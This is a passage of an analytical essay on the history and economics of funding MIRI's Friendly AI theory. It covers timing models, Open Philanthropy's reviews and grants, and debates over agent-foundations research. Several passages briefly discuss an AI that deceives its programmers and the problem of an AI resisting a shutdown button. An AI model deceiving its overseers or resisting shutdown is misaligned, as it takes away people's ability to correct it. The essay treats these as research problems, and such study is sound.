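Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tries to identify which work gains from an early start in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Ord calls the main reason to wait *nearsightedness*. Someone might spend ten years working to make self-improving AI safe and then learn that another risk mattered more, that a different part of the AI problem was the critical one, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in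 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

Four other considerations favour an early start:

- *Course setting* means finding out whether you are heading in the right direction and turning if you aren't. If a movement is training specialists for one risk when it needs people with more general skills, it gains more by changing course sooner.
- *Self-improvement* means lasting gains in ability, such as a university degree or a better-run organization. The earlier these come, the longer people can use them.
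- *Growth* means using labour or money to get more of it. Ord reckoned that an investment might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, while an hour spent early on bringing people into a movement might well produce a hundred hours later. But growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it collapse.
- *Serial depth* is the number of stages that have to follow one another, as the floors of a skyscraper do. If research has many such stages, it may have to start long before anyone needs the result.

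Ord cited a survey in which AI experts' median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. He concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, earns academic respect or keeps a movement together.

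Karnofsky also objected that the institute seemed to spend most of its time on things other than theory, such as forum posts and rationality training. By Ord's reasoning, that might have been the right choice for 2011 if these activities brought in people who would later do good research. But Karnofsky doubted that the institute was attracting the sort of people who would matter for building AGI.

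After writing the essay, Ord added a consideration from Owen Cotton-Barratt. If AGI comes early, few people will have worked on safety by then, so each person's work is more likely to make the difference. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compares work aimed at AGI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AGI arriving 20 to 70 years away. He took the median of his colleagues' estimates for each number he needed. They thought the early date 0.22 times as likely as the later one and current work 1.5 times as relevant to it. They also expected the field to have ten times the total resources if AGI came later. The value of the early-AGI work relative to the other is then

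$$0.22 \times 1.5 \times 10 = 3.3.$$

Cotton-Barratt then assumed that work attracts more work, so that anyone who adds 1 per cent to the field's total today makes it 1 per cent larger from then on. Under this assumption, the comparison depends on how much work people have already done on each problem, and the size of the future field no longer matters. His colleagues' median estimate was that three times as much work had been done on the later problem, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes work aimed at the later date about one and a half times as valuable. The same donor might therefore prefer the early date when paying for research and the later one when paying for growing the field.

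### Work that money can't hurry

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) thought the most likely reason for failing to get Friendly AI was serial depth, the number of insights that had to come one after another. Many teams working in parallel could cobble together an unfriendly AI with help from faster computers, but a theory of stable self-improvement would need more mathematics and deeper ideas. He therefore suspected that slower economic growth might be good news, since he would rather live in a world where unfriendly AI was due in 2055 than one where it was due in 2035.

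Suppose the theory requires 15 insights, and each takes at least a year once researchers have the previous one. If donors begin paying ten years before the deadline, no budget will get researchers past the tenth insight, even one that would have been enough over 15 years.

Nobody knew whether Friendliness was this kind of problem. In the 2019 exchange, Hanson said that solving problems is mostly a matter of total resources, not time. Somebody replied that 50 Einsteins would not have invented general relativity 50 times as fast. Another commenter thought that if the problem needs a single breakthrough, more independent teams have more chances of finding it. Ord was less certain about serial depth than about his other considerations, because the business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most. In 2020, a reader who found the idea intuitive but couldn't find an article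 explaining it posted a forum question titled *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*. Somebody linked Yudkowsky's post, and another reader pointed to an interview in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano appears to reject the claim.

### A dollar now or a dollar in ten years

A small calculation combines these considerations. Suppose a donor can spend a dollar on theory now, or invest it and spend the proceeds in ten years. Let *q* be the chance that AGI arrives within those ten years, in which case the saved money is useless. Otherwise, the saved dollar grows to *R* dollars. Let *n* be the value of a dollar of research done now, as a fraction of its value if done in ten years, when people know more about the target.

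The field's size comes in through the logarithmic model, in which a dollar's chance of being decisive is inversely proportional to everyone's total spending by the deadline. If that total will be *k* times larger by a late deadline than by an early one, a dollar counts *k* times as much when the deadline is early. The value of spending now, divided by the value of saving, is

$$\frac{n\,[\,qk + (1-q)\,]}{(1-q)\,R}.$$

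Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of AGI within ten years, the field's total spending will be ten times larger by the late deadline, and research done now is worth half as much as research done later. At 5 per cent a year after inflation, a dollar saved for ten years grows to $1.63. Spending now is worth 0.5 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.95, and saving is worth 0.9 × 1.63 = 1.47. Spending now is therefore worth 0.65 times as much as saving, so the donor should save.

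| Change to the example | Value of spending now, relative to saving |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.65 |
| No chance of AGI within ten years | 0.31 |
| 25% chance of AGI within ten years | 1.33 |
| Research done now is worth a tenth as much | 0.13 |
| The field's total is 30 times larger by the late deadline | 1.33 |
| Investments only keep up with inflation | 1.06 |
| Half of the saved money is useless because the work can't be hurried | 1.30 |
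| Each dollar spent now brings in two more after ten years | 1.88 |

With the other numbers unchanged, the answer reverses when the chance of AGI within ten years passes about 18 per cent. A larger future field favours spending now only because AGI might arrive before the field has grown. If the donor is sure that it won't, *k* has no effect and saving is better by about three to one. The last two rows reverse the answer without changing the deadline, so a donor who thinks AGI is far away can still have a good reason to start. The comparison undervalues early research because it uses the same *n* whenever AGI arrives. Research done now should be more relevant if AGI comes soon. If it loses no value in that case, the two options are almost equal.

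Nobody built an AGI between 2011 and 2021, so a donor who had saved could still have used the money. Much more funding was also available by then. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) cites an estimate that the effective altruism movement had about $46 billion at the end of 2021. But savings can disappear. The FTX Foundation, one of the funders the paper mentions, collapsed within weeks along with the cryptocurrency exchange that funded it.

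Cook and Corlouer used a more detailed model to estimate how quickly funders should spend their capital. It included investment returns, diminishing returns to research, and the possibility of a warning shortly before AGI arrives. In most cases the best rate was at least 5 per cent a year, while funders were spending at most 3 per cent. If AGI was likely around 2030 and safety was hard, the best rate this decade was about 35 per cent, and if AGI was likely around 2050, it was closer to 6 per cent. Assuming that research was highly serial raised the best rate, as Yudkowsky would have expected, but so did assuming that it was easy to divide among many people. This suggests that settling the argument about serial depth might not have changed the advice.

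Ord returned to the question in *Broad timelines* (2026). His median date for AI that transforms the world is 2038, and his 80 per cent range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He recommends a mix of urgent work and projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field. One reader agreed with much of this but thought most people should still focus on the possibility that such AI arrives soon.

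### Can AI do the theory instead?

The prediction that better tools would overtake early theory is now partly testable, because AI has started to settle famous open problems. One of them, 3SUM, is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* integers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, and most specialists believed that no method could lower the exponent. They also believed that no method could lower the exponent of 3 for all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes both beliefs, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, discovered the algorithm.

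For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent alone saves only about 1 per cent of the steps. The result matters because so many people had tried and failed to lower the exponents. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, reproduces a draft from about two years earlier that gives those failures as a reason to believe both conjectures. Later in October, Anthropic published *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), in which an internal Claude model refutes another standard conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic puzzle, must grow exponentially with the number of variables.

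These results are strong evidence for Karnofsky's view that later tools would be far better. A donor who saved money in 2011 to pay for difficult proofs could now get some of them by paying for computing time. But in these cases the AI built on a great deal of earlier human work. Computer scientists had already stated the conjectures precisely and shown that a fast enough method for finding triangles in certain sparse networks would solve both 3SUM and APSP.

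Claude's proof uses an approach that Virginia Vassilevska Williams had already suggested to her students. She had been convinced since 2019 that some related conjectures were false, and one student, Shyan Akmal, wrote up some unsuccessful attempts to refute them. No one worked on the notes after March 2023. Vassilevska Williams has since concluded that two simple prompts to a publicly available model, along with those notes and two older papers, would have been enough.

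Nobody had yet defined friendliness mathematically, so it had no counterpart to the 3SUM conjecture. Early work was meant to supply some proofs, but its most important purpose was to find the right statement to prove.

Better proof-checking doesn't settle which goals an AI should have. Anthropic's 3-SAT result comes with a version in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step. The page hosting the paper lists human understanding of it as only "some parts", yet people can trust the result because computer scientists agree on what 3-SAT is. A computer could just as well check a proof that an AI will always pursue a disastrous goal, such as maximizing smiles.

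AI can probably help with statements too. It could propose definitions of Friendliness, show where they contradict each other, and find situations in which they recommend something terrible. People would then have to decide which definition captures what they want. They could ask the AI, but they would then be relying on its goals, which the theory was supposed to get right. Karnofsky's hope that a tool AI would help with Friendliness is most plausible where people can check the answer for themselves.

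AI also weakens the argument from serial depth, but may not defeat it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers what happens if AI takes over research but running many copies at once doesn't make the work much faster. Progress would then speed up less, or there might be no explosion. But each AI might develop better research judgement much faster than people do, which would shorten the sequence of research steps. Human researchers still contribute to that sequence. In November 2026, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, by Chan, Itakura and colleagues, presented a different fast method for 3SUM, with a complete solution about five pages long.

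If proofs become easy to produce, a well-chosen statement becomes more valuable, because people can find out much sooner what follows from it. That strengthens the case for early theory, but only for statements that still apply to the machines people end up building. Today's neural networks have no written goal function. A good account of what humans value would still have been useful, and the institute could have started on it before anyone knew what AGI would look like.

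## What did funders ask for, and how did they decide?

Karnofsky couldn't measure how close the institute was to a theory of Friendliness, so he looked for other signs that its staff could find one. In the February 2011 interview, he said he didn't put much weight on his own intuitions because he knew so little about AI research. He paid more attention to people who should know more than he did, and they mostly ignored the institute's arguments or disagreed with them for similar reasons to his. Many impressive people had spoken at the Singularity Summit, but few had endorsed the institute's mission and its ability to carry it out.

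He wanted achievements that an outsider could recognize, things many people try to do and few manage, such as patents, publications and products that sell. The institute didn't need any of these to work out a theory, but he thought people with rare insight should be able to use it to produce one, perhaps speech recognition or translation software. Trying would also make them answer to more than their own intuitions. The staff replied that publishing knowledge useful for building AGI could work against their mission, and that they had often changed direction, as when Yudkowsky dropped Flare. They also said that Jaan Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to their ideas and had found nobody.

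### Karnofsky's tests

By May 2012, when Karnofsky explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute, he had a longer list of requirements. He put a lot of weight on the people because the institute wasn't repeating a proven approach, so it had no earlier results for him to check.

He wanted clear arguments, but he had read most of what the institute had published and found no clear answer to his main objections. One of the institute's goals was to make people aware of the danger, so he took this as evidence against its general competence. He still wanted endorsements. People had told him that Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil were supporters, but he knew of no public statement in which either agreed with the institute's specific views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which fits badly with the belief that AGI will be a catastrophe by default.

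Karnofsky also looked for ways the institute could tell whether it was doing well. A charity can't judge this by sales, as a company can, so it has to set its own tests, and he thought goals such as "publish more papers" were too vague to hold anyone to. He also wanted the institute's activities to match its goal, and he didn't think they did.

All of these tests assess the applicant rather than the idea, so a group could pass every one while looking for a theory that doesn't exist. A successful translation program would have shown that the staff could write software, but hardly that they could define what is good for humans. The tests make most sense as a way to judge whether these particular people could find a theory if one existed, which was one of the doubts about feasibility.

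Karnofsky thought the argument for giving the institute some money was stronger than the argument for giving it as much as it already had. He didn't conclude that it should close, and he promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies.

### What the institute changed

Muehlhauser replied in the comments under Karnofsky's post with a list of changes since September 2011, the month he joined the staff. Before then the institute had no strategic plan, no list of the research problems it was working on and no usable donor database, and it had ignored its accountant's recommendations. Now it had the plan, the list and the database, and three or four people regularly checked its bank accounts. It also expected more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined. Muehlhauser said the changes showed only that the institute was finally reaching a "basic" level of organization,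 not that it was looking great.

Yudkowsky added that none of this could have happened if donors had waited to see improvements before giving. Muehlhauser disagreed. The list of research problems had taken him 16 hours, and he could have found much of the rest in a *For Dummies* book about running nonprofits. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice before. Yudkowsky clarified that he had known he couldn't run the organization himself, and that donations had kept it alive until it found somebody who could. Both may be right. The improvements took little work, but if donors had refused to fund a badly run institute, it might have closed before Muehlhauser could improve it.

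In his *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), Muehlhauser accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague and that its staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. He said it lacked impressive endorsements because it hadn't tried very hard to get them. He was less willing to develop commercial products, which he thought would distract from the mission, and he pointed out that a forecast about the next 30 years can't provide quick feedback. To explain the mismatch between the institute's goals and its activities, he said that a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem, and that the institute had been building a movement to find both.

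Muehlhauser also listed several ways in which Friendly AI might be even harder than Karnofsky supposed, including that the idea might be incoherent. The human brain proves that general intelligence is possible, but we have no such proof that a machine can stably pursue a set of preferences about the world. He thought people should try anyway, because not trying would almost certainly end in an unfriendly AI.

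He answered the objection that later developments would make the theory obsolete by saying that the team's job was to become experts who could tell which research would stay relevant. This makes the plan less fragile because it doesn't depend on one theory. It also makes the team harder for funders to judge, because no single missing result would show that the team had failed.

### Five papers and a hundred hours

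Four years later Karnofsky had to decide again, this time for Open Philanthropy, the funder that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. By then the institute had become MIRI and moved to full-time technical research, so its activities matched its goal much better. Open Philanthropy had also made AI risk one of its main causes, partly because of its conversations with MIRI. Open Philanthropy's staff still found the research very hard to assess, so they asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months and had specialists review them.

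All five came from MIRI's highly reliable agent design programme. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own. The other four were about logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. They were Vadim Kosoy's unfinished draft *Optimal Predictors*, the papers *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, and an unpublished result called logical induction.

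Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written works. Outside academics also reviewed each work, and in total they were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI wanted to keep logical induction confidential at the time, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, heard a presentation of it and wrote reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research would make AI safer. Then the staff and advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

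Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Opinions of Kosoy's draft were very mixed. The advisers judged that the five results together were what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. That is a poor return for an organization that spent $1.65 million in 2015, but the comparison is a little unfair because the five results were only a selection. Open Philanthropy had also asked MIRI to favour newer staff, to learn what additional researchers would contribute.

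The advisers generally didn't think solving MIRI's research problems was crucial for safety. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the most capable AIs are built with deep learning.

### Why $500,000?

A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy decided against it because of the review, but gave $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. Its staff thought they could have defended any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose one that would accurately signal their attitude. The $500,000 was about what they expected to give the better academic researchers in the field.

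One reason for giving anything was that the review might be wrong. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was also the most optimistic about it. Even if the research was better than it looked, other funders were unlikely to pay for it. MIRI might also bring more people into the field, and its staff were unusually alert to how standard approaches could fail. Some of them had just started a second programme, on machine learning, which might turn out better.

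Other reasons for supporting MIRI had little to do with the theory. The advisers and staff agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having described the problem of giving AI the right goals as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was discussing it. MIRI's senior staff had also spent a lot of time helping with the review. Rewarding past work can be sensible because it encourages people to take up neglected problems, but it doesn't make future theorems more likely to be useful.

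Open Philanthropy also listed reasons for caution, including its view that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem or afraid of being associated with MIRI. It expected to renew the grant after a year but planned a deeper reassessment after two. To continue funding MIRI beyond that, it would probably need a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the theory, impressive results on machine learning, or some other new benefit.

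### Dewey's 10 per cent

Dewey set out his own view of the research in 2017, after he and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for it. In the version he found most convincing, people won't be able to correct some advanced AIs once these become capable enough, so designers first need a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and make decisions. Without one, they will probably make many mistakes, and even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic.

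He agreed with much of this. He found the existing mathematical descriptions of an ideal reasoner, such as AIXI, unsatisfying in much the same way MIRI did, and he thought people should worry about any advanced AI whose workings gave them no reason for confidence. But he thought MIRI's kind of theory had only about a 25 per cent chance of applying to the AIs people would build. He knew of no one who had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI. The theory might require too much computation, or describe AIs in terms that don't match how they work. He said that successful attempts to use such a theory on existing AIs would be most likely to change his mind.

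He also thought a very promising theory would have convinced more AI researchers than this one had. Given both doubts, he estimated about a 20 per cent chance that a mature version would significantly help people build safe AI if they did relatively little other research on the problem.

Other people were doing such research, however. Dewey was most hopeful about training AIs to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of. Such an AI could reach a very harmful decision only through steps that people had endorsed. It wouldn't have to understand people perfectly, since even a vague idea of what they want would include not dying. Designers could also train it to notice unfamiliar situations and check with people before acting. If that approach worked, MIRI's theory would add little. Dewey expected other research to make the theory unnecessary in about half of the cases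 where it would otherwise have helped, so he lowered his estimate to about 10 per cent.

Dewey estimated a 10 per cent chance that real AI systems could use the theory if somebody finished it. He left open whether anyone could finish it, so a donor also had to estimate how likely that was. If researchers had a one in five chance of finishing in time, the chance that the theory would help would have been 2 per cent.

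Dewey's estimate didn't settle how much to spend, and some of his other reasons favored spending more while others favored spending less. Few others would pay for this work, so Open Philanthropy's support could matter a great deal if the theory proved important. MIRI could also use more money immediately, while most technical safety research took a lot of staff time to set up. But Dewey expected most of the grants' value to come from producing more people who understood both machine learning and its risks. MIRI's theory was worse at that than other safety research because it attracted so few AI researchers.

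He therefore wanted to fund enough of the work to keep gathering evidence about it and to let other researchers come across it, so that people would have a fair chance of finding out if it was more important than it seemed. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this, and as far as he knew its staff didn't consider it too small to make steady progress. This is again the argument for a pilot study. A 10 per cent chance can justify keeping a team together without justifying a larger one, because a second team of the same kind would advance the theory faster but wouldn't do much more to show whether real AI systems could use it.

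### Soares's reply

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, called this a decent summary but thought it misdescribed the danger. He didn't expect most mistakes to be catastrophic. He thought a seriously flawed design would most likely produce an AI that didn't work, and next most likely one that misbehaved so obviously that nobody would release it. He worried more about choices that look small early on but are very hard to reverse. For example, the designers of the programming language C decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that decision was still causing security holes decades later.

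Soares also said that an AGI's code didn't have to be free of bugs or proved safe to be worth running. This was much more moderate than MIRI's position in 2013, when it said that an AI "definitely won't work" unless its makers prove it correct. The moderate position is easier to believe, but it makes the theory sound less necessary.

Soares also didn't expect each piece of theory to prevent a particular disaster. MIRI worked on logical uncertainty because any AI that reasons about the physical world has to deal with it, and because people who understand an AI's reasoning are better placed to direct it. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) quotes him as expecting such problems to help "in a gestalt way" with many kinds of failure. The explanation about logical uncertainty confused Dewey because it didn't start from a particular failure,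 so he asked for an example of one that these topics would address. Soares replied that MIRI did have definite failures in mind, such as an AI that misleads its programmers, but that there usually wasn't a simple link between one open problem and one failure. Basic science may well work this way, but the lack of a simple link makes it harder for a funder to check whether the theory is useful.

### Larger grants for similar reasons

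Dewey thought MIRI was about the right size, but the grants soon grew.

| Date | Grant | Average per year | Stated reason for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000, with renewal likely | $0.5 million | Some value in MIRI, despite strong reservations about its research |
| October 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | $1.25 million | A very positive review of logical induction, and less worry about what a large grant would signal |
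| February 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | $1.33 million | A committee's averaged votes |
| 2020 | $7.70 million over two years | $3.85 million | A committee's averaged votes |

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) explains the first increase. A machine learning researcher interested in AI safety, whom others in the field generally considered outstanding, had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had never found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's work. It remained sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so a large grant to MIRI no longer looked like a special endorsement. It aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

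In 2019 a committee took over the decision. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) states that the pros and cons were much the same as before and that the committee set the grant amount by combining its members' judgements. That amount includes money added in November 2019. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation for the 2020 grant.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, staff and trusted outside advisers read and discussed the organizations' submissions, and each proposed how to divide a fixed budget among the organizations. Open Philanthropy set the final grants by averaging these proposals, rather than by majority decision, so that each member's judgement would count. Averaging gives an enthusiastic member a lot of influence. If four members propose $0, $1 million, $1 million and $6 million for an organization, the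 average is $2 million, twice what the middle two wanted.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it wasn't vetting these organizations as closely as it would have liked, and that individual donors sometimes believed its investigations were deeper than they were. A donor in 2020 could easily have taken the $7.7 million grant as a sign that specialists had examined the theory again and liked it, but Open Philanthropy's stated reasoning included no such finding. MIRI (2020) called the award its largest to date. Together with the rest of the 2019 grant, it came to $4.38 million a year, or about 60 per cent of MIRI's expected budget. That implies planned spending of around $7.3 million a year, more than three times MIRI's budget at the time of the 2016 review. Open Philanthropy had gone from keeping a small team going to paying for most of a large one, and it published few reasons for the change.

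MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits Open Philanthropy with a total of $15.9 million. Other gifts in 2020 and 2021 helped MIRI go without a fundraiser until December 2025. By then, according to MIRI (2025), its main work had shifted from technical research to warning the public about superintelligence and advising governments on how to stop it. The fundraiser brought in about $3.4 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports a further $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. These donors were mainly supporting a public campaign, so their gifts aren't evidence that anyone had come to believe in the theory.

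### A portfolio of assumptions

Funders can also judge a programme by what it adds to everyone else's work. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that researchers who don't know what future AI will look like should spread their work across different assumptions, so that some assumptions turn out to be right. Industry researchers tended to assume that advanced AI would resemble present systems, which would make experiments on those systems worthwhile. MIRI assumed less resemblance and worked from first principles. It also pictured an AI as a single unified agent instead of a collection of parts. Krakovna called MIRI's research somewhat controversial but useful, because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions.

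Kitcher's argument for backing a long shot applies here, since a second approach matters only if the first one fails. But if both approaches rely on the same assumptions and the first fails, the second probably will too, so it will add little.

The comparison with a financial portfolio is partly misleading, because investors diversify to make their returns steadier and accept a lower average return in exchange. A donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe doesn't need steady returns and should put each dollar where it lowers the risk most. Spreading money around often does that, because the first few researchers on a neglected approach tend to add more than the thousandth on a popular one. But if an approach is useless until somebody completes it, giving a little to each of ten such approaches may achieve nothing. Krakovna also restricted the argument to *reasonable* assumptions, so a funder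 still has to decide which assumptions qualify. The argument supports having a group like MIRI in the field, but is no reason to prefer a budget of $7 million to one of $2 million.

### Four cases for the same research

Funders found the decision difficult partly because supporters defended the research in different ways. Rice's *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (2020) looked for the central disagreement and concluded that it depended on which defence people had in mind. The later paper by Rice and Manheim distinguishes four defences.

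| Case | What the research has to produce | Point on which the case turns |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some insight that is useful for safety | Whether the work helps safety more than it speeds up dangerous AI |
| Deconfusion | Clearer ideas about agents and reasoning | Whether an imprecise theory can help people make an AI safe |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up | Whether such a theory exists, and whether people can use it on AGI |
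| Prediction | A theory that predicts roughly what any agent will do, however people built it | Whether one theory can cover every kind of agent |

MIRI's own researchers mostly argued for deconfusion. They compared designing a safe AI without it to planning a moon landing before anyone had invented calculus. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that an imprecise theory is little use for conclusions several steps removed from it. In economics, for example, a rough account of how individuals behave may help explain a market but explains very little about inflation. A theory of ideal agents would have to inform machine learning, which would then have to inform the design of AGI, and Shah doubted that MIRI's theories would ever be precise enough to remain useful through both steps. Christiano suspected that good reasoning is messy in its details, in which case no precise theory of it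 exists. Dewey mostly doubted that a precise theory would be useful, since AIXI is precise and had not helped anyone with a real AI.

Prediction is the most ambitious case because it requires people to understand every advanced AI, including neural networks whose workings are obscure. Precise specification requires them to understand only one. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for prediction, although critics sometimes attacked MIRI as if it had. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, said he was working towards it.

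Rice and Manheim combine the three stronger cases into one logical expression. Let *S* mean that AI safety matters and *M* that safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed. *I* means that an imprecise theory helps, *F* that people can find a precise theory of rationality, *U* that they can use it to make AGI safe, and *R* that they can find a theory that predicts arbitrary agents. The research deserves top priority if

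$$S \land M \land (I \lor (F \land U) \lor R),$$

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Every version requires *M*. A donor who thinks machine learning safety has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding can't give the whole expression more than 30 per cent, however good the theory looks. This is why Dewey's hopes for learning from humans mattered so much to his estimate.

But the expression sets the standard for *top priority*, which is much higher than the standard for a grant. A funder can reject *M* and still pay for the theory as one ingredient among several. A commenter on Rice's post suggested taking all the research that mainstream AI will complete anyway before AGI, asking what is the least that people would have to add to make the AGI safe, and working on whatever is most likely to be part of that addition. By that standard, the theory doesn't have to produce a safe AI on its own, and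 the fact that hardly anyone else will do the work counts in its favor.

### When does experts' lack of interest count against a programme?

Karnofsky in 2011 and Dewey in 2017 both thought it was a bad sign that so few specialists supported the research, but Dewey had better grounds. In 2011 most AI researchers had never examined the institute's work, so their lack of support wasn't evidence about its merits. Researchers may also have good reasons to avoid a subject that are unrelated to its merits, such as not knowing how to publish on it or fearing for their reputations. They can decline to work on it without thinking that nobody should.

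The 2016 review addressed the problem of people who hadn't looked at MIRI's work by having qualified people examine it. Before the review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is right, the review should hardly change anyone's mind.

Suppose a funder thinks the research has a 20 per cent chance of being highly valuable, and expects reviewers to be unimpressed 90 per cent of the time if it isn't. If MIRI is right and reviewers would also be unimpressed by valuable research 80 per cent of the time, a negative review lowers the chance only to 18 per cent. If they would be unimpressed by valuable research just 30 per cent of the time, a negative review lowers it to about 8 per cent.

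Dewey had some evidence about which of these was closer to the truth. The reviewers had described the papers accurately and praised one of them, which people who simply disliked MIRI would have been less likely to do. AI researchers had also shown far more interest in other topics MIRI had promoted, such as how to specify human values and build an AI that accepts correction, so they were evidently willing to take up MIRI's ideas when they saw the point of them.

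A very small number of philosophers had seriously examined MIRI's work on decision theory, and what they told him convinced him that it was a significant advance, even though few philosophers in general supported it. He blamed the lack of support on social and communication problems, which he thought could in principle have affected AI researchers' views too. But unlike those philosophers, most of the AI researchers who had looked closely were not impressed.

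Researchers' praise for the work needs as much scrutiny as their indifference to it. The 2017 increase relied heavily on one enthusiastic review, and how much that review should count depends on how many comparable researchers had considered the work. If each of 20 researchers has a 5 per cent chance of being excited by worthless research, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will be.

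A professor of computer science can judge how difficult a proof is without being qualified to say whether the theorem will make AI safer. Few people had thought much about safety, and many of them were close to the dispute. Amodei and Steinhardt had argued against MIRI's approach in 2013, while Christiano had worked with its researchers. Christiano may have been optimistic because he understood the subject better, as Open Philanthropy suggested, or people who see promise in a subject may be the ones who keep thinking about it.

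Funders can reduce this problem by paying someone with no stake in the answer to study the work for much longer than an ordinary review. Dewey probably came closest to that. After 100 hours of study, he still found the case for the theory hard to state, but he gave it far better odds than he would have by only counting its supporters among AI researchers.

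## What did the research produce, and what does that show about the decision to fund it?

The research that Open Philanthropy's reviewers found so hard to assess came from a technical agenda MIRI had published a little earlier. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) divides the goal of a Friendly AI into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it is given, stating good goals formally, and making sure the agent helps people correct it, because its designers will make mistakes. The agenda breaks these challenges into six topics and 14 named technical problems, plus a philosophical one about how to act when you are unsure what is right.

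This was the closest MIRI came to the taskification that multifoliaterose had asked for in 2010. But Soares and Fallenstein chose the problems partly because people could start on them. They also wanted problems that few others were studying, mattered for safety in particular, and could not safely be left to an AI. An AI with a reason to deceive its programmers should not be relied on to design one without such a reason. They admitted it was "less clear" whether anyone could fully solve the problems. Solving all 14 would still have left a great deal of work on real systems.

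Soares and Fallenstein explained the purpose of the theory with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a position doesn't determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal way for a machine to play, by searching the tree of possible games. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers learned from Shannon's description what their shortcuts should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of general intelligence.

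Some of the problems are hard to state precisely, even though they sound almost trivial. In one, two copies of a program must each choose whether to cooperate with the other or betray it. Standard causal reasoning holds the other copy's choice fixed and recommends betrayal, although the copies always do the same thing and would both gain by cooperating. To do better, a program needs a way to work out what would happen if it made a choice that it won't in fact make. Another problem is to give an AI preferences that make it shut down when somebody presses a button, without giving it an incentive to press the button itself or stop anyone else from pressing it.

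### Can an AI trust its own successor?

Yudkowsky had hoped for an AI that would prove that each change to its own code was safe before making it. In 2013 he and Marcello Herreshoff described a basic difficulty with this plan in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build a successor like itself, which will build another, and so on.

Imagine an agent that acts only after proving, from a set of axioms *T*, that the action is safe. It wants to build a smarter successor with the same axioms and the same rule. It can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, or the successor wouldn't be smarter. All it knows is that the successor will prove each action safe first. It therefore has to reason from "*T* proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe". If □φ means "*T* proves φ", the agent needs

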